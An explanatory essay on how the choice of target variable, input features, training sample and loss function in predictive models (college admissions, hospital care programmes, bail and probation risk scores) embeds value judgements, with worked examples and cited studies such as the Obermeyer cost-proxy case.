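# Objectives and Input Features in Predictive Models as Political Choices

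## What do people decide before a predictive model is trained?

A predictive model is a rule, fitted to past cases, that turns facts about a new case into an estimate of some outcome. Lenders use such models to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, courts to estimate whether a defendant will come back for trial, and hospitals to estimate which patients will need more care. Before a computer can fit a model, people have to decide which outcome the model should predict, how to count its errors and which facts about a person it may use. Those decisions affect who gets a loan or a place on a care programme, and people disagree about them for moral and political reasons as well as technical ones.

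### A college choosing applicants

Suppose a college has more applicants than places. Its past cases are the records of students it admitted in earlier years. Each record contains features, the facts about a case that a model takes as input. For simplicity, this example has only one feature, the student's average school mark out of ten. The college must also choose a target variable, or label, which is the recorded outcome that the model will predict. The admissions office chooses the first-year grade, on a scale from 0 to 4.

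| Past student | School average | First-year grade | Years in public service in the decade after college |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2.0 | 6 |
| B | 7 | 2.8 | 5 |
| C | 8 | 2.6 | 3 |
| D | 9 | 3.4 | 2 |

The office decides that the model will be a straight line, so the predicted grade equals a number *m* times the school average, plus a number *b*. Training means finding *m* and *b*. This requires a loss function, a formula that measures how bad each prediction error is. The usual one for a line is the square of the error. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023) use this kind of line-fitting in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* to show that training is an optimisation problem, in which the computer searches all possible lines for the one with the smallest sum of squared errors.

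For these four students, the straight line with the lowest average loss has *m* = 0.4 and *b* = −0.3. It predicts a grade of 2.5 for Student B, who has a school average of 7. The real grade is 2.8, so the error is 0.3 and the loss is 0.09. The average loss is 0.05.

That line is the finished model. It predicts a grade of 2.3 for an applicant with a school average of 6.5, and 3.1 for one with 8.5. If the college wants to use these predictions to decide whom to admit, it also needs a decision threshold, which is a predicted value (in most applications a risk) above which it treats a case differently. A threshold of 2.5 would admit everyone with a school average above 7.

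Real colleges differ on this last point. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes a selective American university where admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application, but no score by itself admitted or eliminated anyone. In Denmark, rankings settle admission directly. For *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy* (2024), Nielsen, Raaschou-Pedersen and colleagues simulated a model that would turn away the lowest-ranked tenth of students in each Danish study programme, a share they took from a government policy that cut university intake by 10%. They also tried ranking all students together, which would make the cuts fall more heavily on programmes with many likely dropouts.

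### The training problem as a formula

The same steps fit on one line:

$$\hat f=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(y_i,\,f(x_{i,S})\big)$$

Training means choosing the rule *f* with the smallest average loss over the *n* past cases, from a family of rules that use only the permitted features.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example | Who or what fixes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| the *n* cases | past cases | four earlier students | people |
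| $y_i$ | target variable for case *i* | first-year grade | people choose which outcome; the records supply the values |
| $x_{i,S}$ | the permitted features, *S*, of case *i* | school average | people choose *S*; the records supply the values |
| $\ell$ | loss function | squared error | people |
| $\mathcal F$ | family of rules | straight lines | people |
| $\hat f$ | finished model | 0.4 × school average − 0.3 | the computer |

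The threshold does not appear in the formula. People set it separately, and they can change it without retraining anything.

Modellers often add terms to the loss, such as a penalty for complicated rules, and may impose constraints, for instance that the model's errors be about equally common among men and women. The objective function is the whole quantity that training minimises or maximises, usually the average loss plus any penalties, subject to any constraints. Laufer and colleagues hold that specifying an objective immediately involves value judgements, because modellers must put some goals into numbers, weigh them against each other and leave others out. Choosing a loss function also sets priorities, and they observe that modellers sometimes pick one simply because it is easy to compute with.

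With one feature, the computer has only two numbers to find, but with three hundred, training also determines which features affect the finished model's predictions and by how much. A candidate feature is one that is available to the training procedure, whether or not the finished model uses it.

### The trainer and the screener

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two algorithms that people tend to treat as one. The screener takes an applicant's characteristics and returns a prediction. The trainer is the procedure that produces the screener from past data. In the college example, the screener is the line, 0.4 × school average − 0.3, and the trainer is everything on the right-hand side of the formula.

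The distinction shows where to look when a model treats a group badly. Kleinberg and colleagues describe the screener as the mechanical result of what people fed into the trainer, in reply to many observers' fear that a machine-learning model might do "literally anything". They name three human choices as the weak point: the outcome to predict, the candidate predictors (here, candidate features) and the training sample.

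A police force that uses a model to hire officers, for example, must choose which outcome the model predicts. Some past officers were good at making arrests and others at building rapport with the community. If the force trains its model to predict arrests, the model will rank highly the applicants who resemble its best arresters, and over time the force will consist mostly of such officers. Once the outcome is chosen, which features matter is mostly a statistical question. If left-handed officers have done about as well as right-handed ones, training will give handedness no weight, so nobody has to decide beforehand whether it should count.

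People still decide which features are available to the model. Suppose an employer records which high school an applicant attended but not the applicant's grades. American high schools remain segregated by race, and minority students attend weaker ones on average, so a model using this data may rank few of them highly. Adding grades would let it identify students who did well at a weaker school. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020) makes the general point that person A can have a higher predicted value than person B with one set of features and a lower one with another.

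The law limits this choice. Nielsen and colleagues trained one set of Danish models on school grades and enrolment details, which Danish admissions law permits, and another on everything in the registers, including facts about students' parents. They scored each model by the chance that it ranks a student who finishes the degree above one who does not. The best model with the permitted features reached 69.6%, and the best with any set of features reached 70.5%, so in this case the legal limit lowered the best score only slightly.

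People also choose the training sample, which looks like the most technical of these choices and is easy to overlook. A college has first-year grades only for the students it admitted, so its records can't show how the applicants it rejected would have done. If women faced hostility on campus and their grades suffered, a model trained on those grades will predict lower grades for the next women who apply.

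Even a small difference in training data can change how a model ranks people. At the American university, Lee and colleagues built two models with the same features and procedure but slightly different past data. The models were about equally accurate overall, yet they placed more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. Lee and colleagues then randomised which model's score officers saw, across 19,545 applications, and found that a more favourable score had little or no effect on an applicant's chances. The officers also read essays and recommendation letters, so this result may not hold where the ranking itself determines the outcome.

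The list of three is probably a little short, because it has no separate entry for the loss function or the family of rules. Mitchell and colleagues note that models of different mathematical form can disagree about individuals and about the gaps between groups. Kleinberg and colleagues also acknowledge that a dishonest designer could hide a penalty for women in the code, or train the model carelessly. They answer that an outsider with the same outcome, features and data could repeat the training and compare the results.

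Much of this diagnosis was already in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2014), published in final form in the *California Law Review* in 2016. The two gave a plainer account in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015), submitted to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the American agency that enforces the law against discrimination at work. They traced discrimination to the target variable and the features, as well as to tainted or unrepresentative examples.

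An employer who wants "good" employees must first define "good" as something measurable. Reasonable people will disagree about the definition, and each definition can affect legally protected groups differently. The employer must also choose the model's input features. Some employers rely on the reputation of an applicant's college, which may be a poor indicator of skill. Members of some protected groups graduate from well-known colleges less often, so a model that uses this feature will assess them less accurately.

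### Why more data cannot choose the target

Now suppose somebody at the college objects to predicting first-year grades, arguing that the college was founded to educate public servants and should predict years in public service instead. The office runs the training again with the same students, feature, loss function and family of rules, changing only the target. The new line is −1.4 × school average + 14.5. It predicts 5.4 years for the applicant with a school average of 6.5 and 2.6 years for the one with 8.5. This reverses their order, so if one place is left, it goes to a different person.

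Neither training run went wrong. Each line is the best available for its own target. The average loss happens to be 0.05 in both cases, but the two losses cannot be compared because one is in squared grade points and the other is in squared years.

Four students is far too small a sample. With ten thousand, the college could estimate both lines much more accurately, and might find that school marks have little to do with public service. It could also hold back some records and test each model on them, as careful modellers do, to see how well the model predicts its target. But that test would not help the college decide whether to train for first-year grades, graduation or public service, because that depends on what the college is for. *The Statistical Compass* (2026), a statistics text, makes the general point that a dataset does not determine its own estimand, the quantity that an analysis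 sets out to estimate. Mitchell and colleagues write that there are often "genuinely different and conflicting goals, which are not resolved by more data", and give the narrowing of higher education to future grades as an example.

Admissions models differ in what they predict. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) predicted first-year grades from more than 13,000 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. The university that Lee and colleagues studied predicted its own past admission decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against this kind of target because any bias in the old decisions passes into the model. Nielsen and colleagues predicted degree completion, partly because Danish programmes receive funding for graduates. They concede that some students get value from a course they never finish and that the right target depends on the stakeholders. Their predictions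 correlated only modestly with students' later grades (between 0.34 and 0.42, where 1 would be perfect agreement), so completion and grades are far from interchangeable.

Facts affect the choice of target. If two targets ranked every applicant alike, nobody would need to argue over them, and a target that no one records can't be used. Comparing targets by a larger goal that both serve still requires a view of what universities are for. Nielsen and colleagues make something like this comparison when they estimate that even their weakest model would bring the Danish state 86 million dollars a year in extra revenue for each cohort, but judging a degree by the taxes that follow from it assumes such a view. Combining the targets into one index also requires a judgment, because somebody must set the weights.

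A choice of this kind is normative because it depends on what ought to be valued, which facts alone cannot settle. It is also political when it binds people who disagree about it, since they may also dispute who gets to make it and by what right. The college's choice of target is both normative and political. Applicants, teachers and whoever pays for the college may all want different things from it, and applicants are bound by the ranking whether or not anyone asked them.

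The complaint that a model is hard to read is separate from objections to these choices. Anyone can work out 0.4 × school average − 0.3 with a pencil, but an applicant who understands this rule completely may still think the college should have predicted something else.

The choice of target often falls to whoever builds the model. *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare about how they pick targets. One, working on a model for university admissions, proposed predicting whether a student's college grade average would exceed 3.0, because other teams had used that target for similar models. Another, working on complications of diabetes, began with heart disease and switched to a measure of kidney function after finding heart disease hard to predict. The data scientists considered whether a target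 captured what they cared about, but they tended to be flexible about that, while several had a fixed minimum for predictive accuracy. The sample was small and recruited through the researchers' own contacts, so it cannot show how common these practices are.

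## Who gains and who loses when the predicted outcome changes?

A hospital that wants to give extra help to the patients who need it most has records of bills, diagnoses, test results and admissions, but not of need itself. Need is the construct, meaning what the decision-maker cares about. The hospital has to predict a proxy outcome, which is a recorded outcome used in place of the construct.

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) describes how Britain's Department for Work and Pensions set out to flag fraudulent benefit claims. Fraud depends on the claimant's intent, which is hard to establish, so the department used any inaccuracy in a claim as a proxy. That label includes honest mistakes as well as fraud.

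A model can predict a proxy perfectly and still direct help to the wrong people. Suppose doctors spend $2,000 a year per chronic illness on patients in group A but $1,600 on patients in group B, who find it harder to get appointments. A model predicts every patient's cost for next year without error. At a predicted cost of $8,000, patients in group A have four illnesses and patients in group B have five. If the hospital offers help to everyone above a certain predicted cost, patients in group B must be sicker than patients in group A to get it.

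### Cost in place of illness

Many large American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give extra attention and resources to patients with complex health needs, and they use commercial algorithms to find candidates. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, published in *Science* in 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of these algorithms, which affected millions of patients. According to Chicago Booth, the business school where one of the researchers worked, patients with risk scores in the 97th percentile or above automatically became candidates for the programme, and those between the 55th and 96th percentiles were flagged for possible enrolment, depending on their doctor's advice.

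The researchers had risk scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of one large health system. According to NIHCM, an American health-care research foundation, the data were unusual because they included both the insurance claims behind the scores and the clinical records. The researchers could therefore compare the number of chronic illnesses, and biomarkers such as laboratory results, between Black and white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients.

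The algorithm predicted future health-care costs, and by that measure it looked fair. It was calibrated for both Black and white patients, meaning that those with the same score went on to have similar costs on average. But Black patients cost less than equally ill white patients because they were less likely to receive treatment. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that more of the spending on Black patients also went to care such as emergency visits for complications of diabetes or high blood pressure.

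Black patients made up 17.7% of those whom the algorithm selected automatically. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that without the bias the share would have been 46.5%. Black patients were about 12% of the sample, so they were over-represented in the programme, and the bias appears only when the comparison accounts for how sick patients were. If the number of places is fixed, correcting the bias would mean that many white patients lose automatic selection to sicker Black patients. PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow up care in hospitals is racially biased* reports that the white share would fall from about 82% to 53%.

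The researchers shared their results with the algorithm's maker, which confirmed them using its own national data on more than 3.5 million patients. Together they tried a target that combined predicted cost with the predicted number of active chronic conditions. PBS and the trade publication Healthcare Dive report that retraining reduced the bias by 84%, while Chicago Booth gives 86%. The original algorithm had failed to account for nearly 50,000 chronic conditions among Black patients, so an 84% reduction would leave about 8,000.

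The researchers thought the original target, cost, was reasonable in some respects. Sicker patients do tend to cost more, and most health systems want to hold down spending. A hospital that runs the programme mainly to save money could argue that cost is what it wants to predict, not a proxy for something else. The researchers argued for predicting chronic conditions instead because the programme "ultimately operates to improve the management of these conditions", as quoted in Healthcare Dive. That is a claim about the programme's purpose, and a finance director and a patient may disagree about it.

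Counting chronic conditions may also miss some of Black patients' illnesses if they get less care, because a doctor has to see a patient before recording a diagnosis.

### Several defensible targets at once

Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023) returned to this case in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, using a public dataset built to resemble the hospital's confidential records. They trained models to predict three targets: total cost, avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) and the number of active chronic conditions. For each model, they selected the 3% of patients with the highest predictions.

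Each model did best on its own target, but usually by a small margin. On most measures, the patients selected by different models accounted for similar shares of all costs or illnesses, within five percentage points of each other, but the share of selected patients who were Black varied by more than ten points. A hospital could therefore substantially change who got help and still predict its original target almost as well. Ten points is still well short of the 29-point gap between 17.7% and 46.5%. The data and models differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that a new target may close only part of the gap.

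A hospital need not choose just one target. It can put the predictions on a common scale and take a weighted average:

$$\hat y(x)=\sum_{k}\alpha_k\,\hat y^{(k)}(x),\qquad \alpha_k\ge 0,\quad \sum_k\alpha_k=1$$

Here $\hat y^{(k)}(x)$ is the prediction for target *k*, and $\alpha_k$ is the weight the hospital gives it. In an invented example, three patients compete for two places, and their predictions are in standard deviations above the average.

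| Patient | Predicted cost | Predicted chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| P | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Q | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| R | 2.2 | 1.8 |

Patient R gets a place regardless of the weights. The other place goes to P if cost has more than about 45% of the weight, and to Q if it has less.

Watson-Daniels and colleagues use the term "multi-target ambiguity" for the share of people whose selection depends on the weights. In this example, it is two thirds. To calculate it for the hospital data, they used a solver to find the highest and lowest rank each patient could reach under any possible weighting. If a patient's range of ranks crosses the cut-off, their selection depends on the weights.

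For comparison, they kept a single target and varied the model instead, allowing any linear model nearly as accurate as the best one. That could change the outcome for slightly more than 2% of patients when the target was total cost, and slightly more than 1% when it was chronic conditions. Changing the weights among the three targets could change it for nearly 5%. The comparison is rough because the single-target formula they cite counts only patients whom the best model selects, while the multi-target formula counts all patients.

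When the hospital selects the top tenth of patients for help, more than half of those selected are the same whichever of these weightings it uses. Watson-Daniels and colleagues call these cases stable and regard the stability as a strong justification for the decision. It is harder to justify refusing someone in Q's position, who would have had a place if the hospital had given a little more weight to illness and a little less to cost.

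They also found that the weights that would select the most Black patients were 5% on total cost, 95% on chronic conditions and zero on avoidable cost. The Allegheny Housing Assessment, a tool for prioritising housing for homeless people, gives its predictions equal weight by simply adding up the chances of inpatient mental health care, a jail booking and four or more emergency-room visits within a year. A person who is very unwell but keeps away from hospitals and the police could score low on all three.

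### Missed court dates, new arrests and violent crime

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. By law, the decision depends on what the defendant would do if released, but which conduct counts varies by place. Judges in New York are supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date. In most other places, judges are also supposed to consider the risk of a new arrest.

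In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) used records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model to predict missed court dates from facts available to the judge, such as criminal record and current charge, then simulated releasing defendants in order of predicted risk. Releasing defendants this way could cut crime by 24.7% without changing the number of people jailed, or cut the number jailed by 41.8% without increasing crime.

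In those New York figures, "crime" means failure to appear in court, as the researchers explain in a footnote. They report that the comparison with judges also holds under other definitions. Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released, so the researchers estimated this for the simulation from the outcomes of similar defendants whom judges released.

Other evidence does not depend on that estimate. Cases reach judges more or less at random, so a stricter judge should jail everyone a lenient judge would jail, plus the riskiest of the rest. Judges in the second most lenient fifth could have found all their extra detainees among the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third came from that group.

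Whether this shows that judges make mistakes depends on what they were trying to do. Suppose a judge releases a defendant who is likely to miss a hearing because three children depend on her. The release looks like a bad prediction if only missed court dates count, but the judge may have predicted the risk correctly and also considered the children. Researchers use the term omitted payoff bias for the error that arises when a comparison counts only the model's target and so misjudges people who also have other aims.

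Kleinberg and colleagues checked two aims that judges might have besides preventing missed hearings. One was racial equity, and the simulated policy could reduce crime and jailing while also reducing the proportion of Black and Hispanic people in jail. The other was preventing violence, which judges might care about more than missed hearings. The model trained only on missed hearings reduced every category of crime the researchers examined, including violent crime, so there is no need to know how much weight a judge gives to each category.

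This is a good answer as far as it goes, but it compares a model with judges. It doesn't help anyone choose between two models that both do better than judges. Training the model on violent crime instead would cut murder, rape and robbery by 57.3% without detaining more people. The same number of people would be in jail, but they would not all be the same people. A defendant with a long list of missed hearings over petty offences might be detained under one target and go home under the other. To choose, somebody has to say how many missed hearings are worth one prevented robbery. (How to put a price on each kind of error is the subject of the next section.)

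The answer also covers only aims that someone has recorded. Kleinberg and colleagues note that jail affects families, makes conviction more likely and reduces later employment, and these harms will be worse for some defendants than for others. The law may not allow judges to weigh these harms at a bail hearing, but an objection on that ground appeals to the legislature's aims and doesn't show that the judge predicted badly.

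A new arrest is also a flawed target because it measures what the police do as well as what the defendant does. Coston notes that many crimes go undetected, enforcement is heavier in some places than in others, and some groups are more likely to be arrested for the same conduct. If police patrol one neighbourhood twice as heavily, its residents may have more arrests without committing more crime, and a model trained on arrests will recommend jailing more of them. Missed court dates depend less on policing, since the court records them itself, but using them as the target treats a defendant who fled the state the same as one who forgot the date.

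Later research has also found errors in judges' predictions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. Both studies concern how accurately judges predict a chosen form of misconduct, so they don't settle which misconduct should count.

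### How teams arrive at a target

The fifteen data scientists whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed usually began with data collected for another purpose and adjusted the target until it seemed good enough, rather than beginning with a construct and looking for the best way to measure it. They also considered how simple the target was to explain, what it would cost to maintain and whether it would work at other institutions. Passi and Barocas found much the same pattern in an earlier eighteen-month study of a corporate data science team, which redefined its task as it learned what data it could get.

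One interviewee wanted to predict the "academic work ethic" of new college students. No record contains this, so the team predicted each student's grades from standardised test scores and treated any shortfall as a sign of poor work ethic. This had some support, since students with a shortfall were more willing to copy homework, and the predictions matched later retention and graduation rates. But a student who works nights to pay the rent might also get lower grades than predicted, and would get the same label as a student who doesn't try.

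People outside the modelling team can also influence the target. Another interviewee had combined several measures into an estimate of student "engagement", believing it more valid than any single measure. Software engineers and product managers distrusted the estimate when it contradicted their beliefs about new product features. The interviewee found a single outcome based on "hard data" easier to justify, and did not use the combined measure in practice.

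Only one interviewee described abandoning a project over a flaw of this kind. The team was building a model to find patients in a general clinic who were at risk of coeliac disease, and it predicted test results accurately. But doctors had ordered the test only for people who already looked ill, so the team could not tell from the records how the model would perform on everyone else. Ordinary accuracy figures did not reveal the problem, and the team found it only by thinking about how patients came to be included in the data.

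### Testing for a target nobody intended

Coston proposes a statistical check for whether a model predicts the wrong thing at least as well as it predicts what its makers intended. A model that does so lacks what psychologists call discriminant validity. A questionnaire for depression, for instance, should not measure anxiety better than it measures depression.

The analyst lists one or more acceptable outcomes and an impermissible one, such as race, then uses held-out records to recalibrate the model's score separately for each outcome, so that it predicts each as well as it can. Next, the analyst calculates each person's loss on every outcome and tests whether the loss tends to be larger for the impermissible one. If it does, the model passes. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive, because the model may be at fault or the sample may be too small.

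Coston tried this test on a model that used admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether law students would earn above-median first-year grades. The acceptable outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed the test for gender but failed it for race, because for 91% of students it predicted race better than it predicted any of the three acceptable outcomes.

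That 91% is weaker evidence than it looks, because 93% of students in this dataset are white. Even an uninformative score would, after recalibration, give every student a 93% chance of being white. For white students, that is a better prediction than the 50% chance it would give them of above-median grades, and recalibration does not remove this advantage. The advantage may also explain why a second model, trained to hide race, failed the test too, although its predictions had a correlation of only 0.10 with race, compared with 0.39 for the first model.

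Another figure from the same study is still troubling, though it does not depend on how many students are white. Given a randomly chosen white student and a randomly chosen non-white student, the first model scores the white student higher 89% of the time. Given one student with above-median first-year grades and one without, it scores the student with the better grades higher only 63% of the time. Some records were missing, particularly for non-white applicants, so the exact numbers may not hold elsewhere. Still, a school that admitted applicants by this score would sort them by race more reliably than by first-year performance.

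Coston also tested COMPAS, a commercial risk score for criminal defendants, on data from Broward County, Florida. The acceptable outcome was re-arrest within two years, and the impermissible ones were being under 25 and being Black. The score did not pass on either, though it missed only narrowly on race (a p-value of 0.0255 against a cut-off of 0.025). The concern about age was that the score might detect little else, not that it used age at all. Coston acknowledges that even a clear pass would not have settled whether re-arrest is a fair measure of crime.

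### Outcomes that researchers declined to predict

*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) compares 484 possible targets using data from a long-running survey of children born in large American cities between 1998 and 2000. The models used information collected up to age nine to predict how the children and their families would be doing when the children were fifteen. The median R² across the targets was 0.03, on a scale where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than guessing the average.

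Some people take results like this as a reason not to predict individual lives at all, and the results also matter for how teams choose targets. The score for household income reached 0.53, while the median was 0.11 for outcomes about parents and 0.02 for outcomes about the teenagers themselves. A team that set out to predict how a child would do could easily end up predicting the family's circumstances if it dropped every target it could not predict well, as some of Guerdan and colleagues' interviewees did.

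Before training any models, Cantrell and colleagues asked whether they could reasonably foresee someone using predictions of each outcome to harm many people, and whether they could foresee someone using them to help many people. If they foresaw harm and no comparable benefit, they left the outcome out by default. They excluded two outcomes for this reason, one recording whether the teenager had ever liked a girl as more than a friend and the other recording the same about a boy. They didn't intend any of their models for use on real people, but they thought someone might misuse the knowledge of how well such outcomes can be predicted.

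The team kept other outcomes that look sensitive, including how often a teenager had sold drugs. They made these decisions in 2022 by discussing them with American conditions in mind, and they offer the framework as an example, not a definitive rule.

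## How does a loss function decide whose errors matter most?

Two teams can predict the same outcome, train on the same records and still treat people differently, because they weigh errors differently. Suppose a probation department wants to predict which of the people it supervises will commit a serious crime within two years, so that it can watch them more closely. Its model can raise a false alarm by flagging someone who would not commit such a crime, or it can miss someone who does. The department has to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one miss.

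### From costs to a threshold

Let $c_{FP}$ be the cost of a false alarm (a false positive) and $c_{FN}$ the cost of a missed case (a false negative), and assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing. If a person's risk is $p$, flagging that person has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$, and not flagging them has an expected cost of $p\,c_{FN}$. Flagging is cheaper when

$$(1-p)\,c_{FP}<p\,c_{FN},\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}$$

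The fraction on the right is the decision threshold. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a more general version and notes that a cost can be money, wasted time or the severity of an illness. Only the ratio of the two costs affects the threshold. If a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9.1%.

Suppose the model scores 1,000 people on probation. It gives 700 of them a 5% risk of committing a serious crime, 200 a 20% risk and 100 a 60% risk. If those risks are right, about 135 people will commit a serious crime: 35 from the first group, 40 from the second and 60 from the third.

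| One miss counts as much as | Threshold | People flagged | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 false alarm | 50% | 100 | 40 | 75 |
| 10 false alarms | 9.1% | 300 | 200 | 35 |
| 20 false alarms | 4.8% | 1,000 | 865 | 0 |

Every row uses the same model. Officials don't have to agree on an exact ratio, since the department would flag the same 300 people at any ratio between 4 and 19. Just above 19, it would flag another 700, of whom 665 would have committed no serious crime.

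A team that never discusses how bad each kind of error is still ends up with a ratio between them. Elkan points out that standard learning methods aim for the highest accuracy, which implicitly sets the threshold at 50% and so treats a missed crime and a false alarm as equally bad. The formula can also be used to work out the ratio from a threshold. Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, study a calculator that recommends taking urine by catheter from feverish small children once the risk of a urinary infection reaches 2%. If correct decisions are counted as harmless, that threshold implies that missing an infection is 49 times as bad as an unnecessary catheter.

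Sometimes one organisation bears the costs of both kinds of error and can look them up. In Elkan's example, a bank decides whether to refuse a card purchase. Refusing an honest customer costs the bank $20, while refusing a thief gains it $20. If the bank approves the purchase, it earns 2% of the price when the customer is honest and loses the whole price otherwise. The bank should therefore refuse a $1,000 purchase when the risk of fraud is above about 4%, but a $50 purchase only when it is above about 23%. Weighing the errors is harder in probation, because a false alarm harms the person on probation and a miss harms the victim of a crime, so no single set of accounts covers both.

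### Rare and expensive cases

Loss functions also matter when the target is a quantity. Suppose five patients have identical features, so a model must predict the same cost for all of them. Their real costs, in thousands of dollars, are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16.

| Prediction | Sum of squared errors | Sum of absolute errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 225 | 15 |
| 4 | 180 | 24 |

With squared loss, the best prediction is 4, the mean. With absolute loss, which is the size of the error, it is 1, the median. Raising the prediction above 1 brings it closer to one patient but further from the other four, so the total absolute loss increases. Squared loss gives the expensive patient more influence because an error of 12 counts sixteen times as much as an error of 3.

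Suppose four patients cost 1 each and a fifth costs 16. Which single prediction is best for all five depends on its use. If a government pays an insurer the predicted cost of each patient, a prediction of 4 covers the total bill of 20. A prediction of 1 is exactly right for four of the five patients, but the insurer would receive only 5 and would have a reason to avoid people who might become expensive. A patient who wants to know what a typical year will cost may find 1 more useful. If each dollar of underestimate counts more than four times as much as a dollar of overestimate, the best single prediction is 16.

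The choice of loss can make an uninformed forecaster look better than an expert. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated a volatile asset price and compared two forecasters. A statistician knew the process behind the price and always forecast the true mean, while a pessimist forecast 0.05 every day. The statistician had the lower average squared error, 5.07 against 7.61, but the pessimist had a slightly lower average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97.

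Gneiting recommends that whoever requests a forecast announce the loss function in advance, or say whether they want a mean, a median or something else. In practice, habit seems to play a large part in the choice. Squared error was the most popular measure in the academic journals Gneiting surveyed, while in three of four business surveys more respondents used absolute error than squared error.

### Larger and smaller groups

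A loss averaged over people gives larger groups more influence. Suppose 90% of patients cost 10 each and the other 10% cost 20 each, and the model has no feature that distinguishes them. Minimizing squared loss gives a single prediction of 11, which is 1 too high for the larger group and 9 too low for the smaller one. If the two groups have equal weight in the objective function, the prediction rises to 15 and is wrong by 5 for everyone.

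Predicting 11 gives every person equal weight and gets the total bill right. Predicting 15 gives each member of the smaller group nine times the weight of each member of the larger one and would overpay an insurer by more than a third, but it does not leave one group with nearly all the error.

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) shows how this imbalance can grow. Speech recognisers make more errors with minority accents, so people with those accents may stop using them. The next version then trains on fewer examples of their speech. In one of the paper's simulations, two groups started with equal numbers of users and similar accuracy, but chance fluctuations made them unequal. After 500 rounds of retraining, almost no data came from one of the groups.

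An alternative is to minimise the average loss of whichever group has the highest:

$$\min_{f}\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\big(y_i,f(x_i)\big)$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of people in group $g$. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (2026) gives this objective for cases where the modeller knows who belongs to which group. Hashimoto and colleagues designed a method that doesn't need that knowledge. It gives extra weight to cases with high losses, whatever their group. The modeller has to supply the minimum size of group that the method should protect. In a test of text autocompletion with paid online workers, the method made minority users more satisfied.

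They compare their approach to the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which favours arrangements that most benefit the worst-off group. The comparison is loose because it treats accuracy as the good to be shared out, and the people a model predicts least accurately are not necessarily the worst off in life.

Focusing on the worst-predicted group can also make predictions less accurate for everyone else. In the example above, this objective gives a prediction of 15. But suppose costs in the smaller group average 20 with a standard deviation of 10, while everyone in the larger group still costs exactly 10. The smaller group's loss is then so high that the objective gives a prediction of 20, twice the real cost of 90% of patients.

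*Minimax Group Fairness* (2020) describes a compromise, which is to find the model with the lowest overall error among those that keep every group's error within a set maximum. Someone has to choose that maximum, and raising it slightly can sometimes reduce overall error a lot.

### How Philadelphia arrived at a ratio

In 2005 Philadelphia's Adult Probation and Parole Department asked the University of Pennsylvania for a way to forecast murder. The department supervised about 50,000 people, and a typical officer was responsible for 150 to 200 of them. In *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees*, Berk, Sherman and colleagues (2009) tried to predict who would be charged with homicide or attempted homicide within two years. Only 322 of the 30,000 cases in their training data, about 1.1%, had that outcome. A model that flagged nobody would have been right about 99%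 of the time, and a conventional statistical model with a 50% threshold flagged only two people.

The researchers therefore asked officials how bad each kind of error would be. Officials thought misses were very serious but were not especially troubled by false alarms. A false alarm would mainly mean paying for extra services, which "might be a good idea regardless", since people whom the model flagged were likely to commit other serious crimes. When pressed for a number, the officials broadly agreed that a miss was about ten times as bad as a false alarm.

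Berk and colleagues built this ratio into the training by changing the mix of charged and uncharged people in the samples the model learned from. They adjusted the mix by trial and error until false alarms outnumbered misses by roughly ten to one. The final model correctly flagged 137 people, missed 185 and raised 1,764 false alarms. They also tried ratios between 7 and 12, and the results did not change enough for officials to object.

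Paul Seed of King's College London objected to the method in a letter, *The use of cost information when defining critical values* (2009). A ratio of costs is not a ratio of error counts. In the example above of 1,000 people, a cost ratio of ten produced 200 false alarms and 35 misses, less than six to one. Seed argued that the researchers should have estimated each person's risk and flagged everyone above 9.1%.

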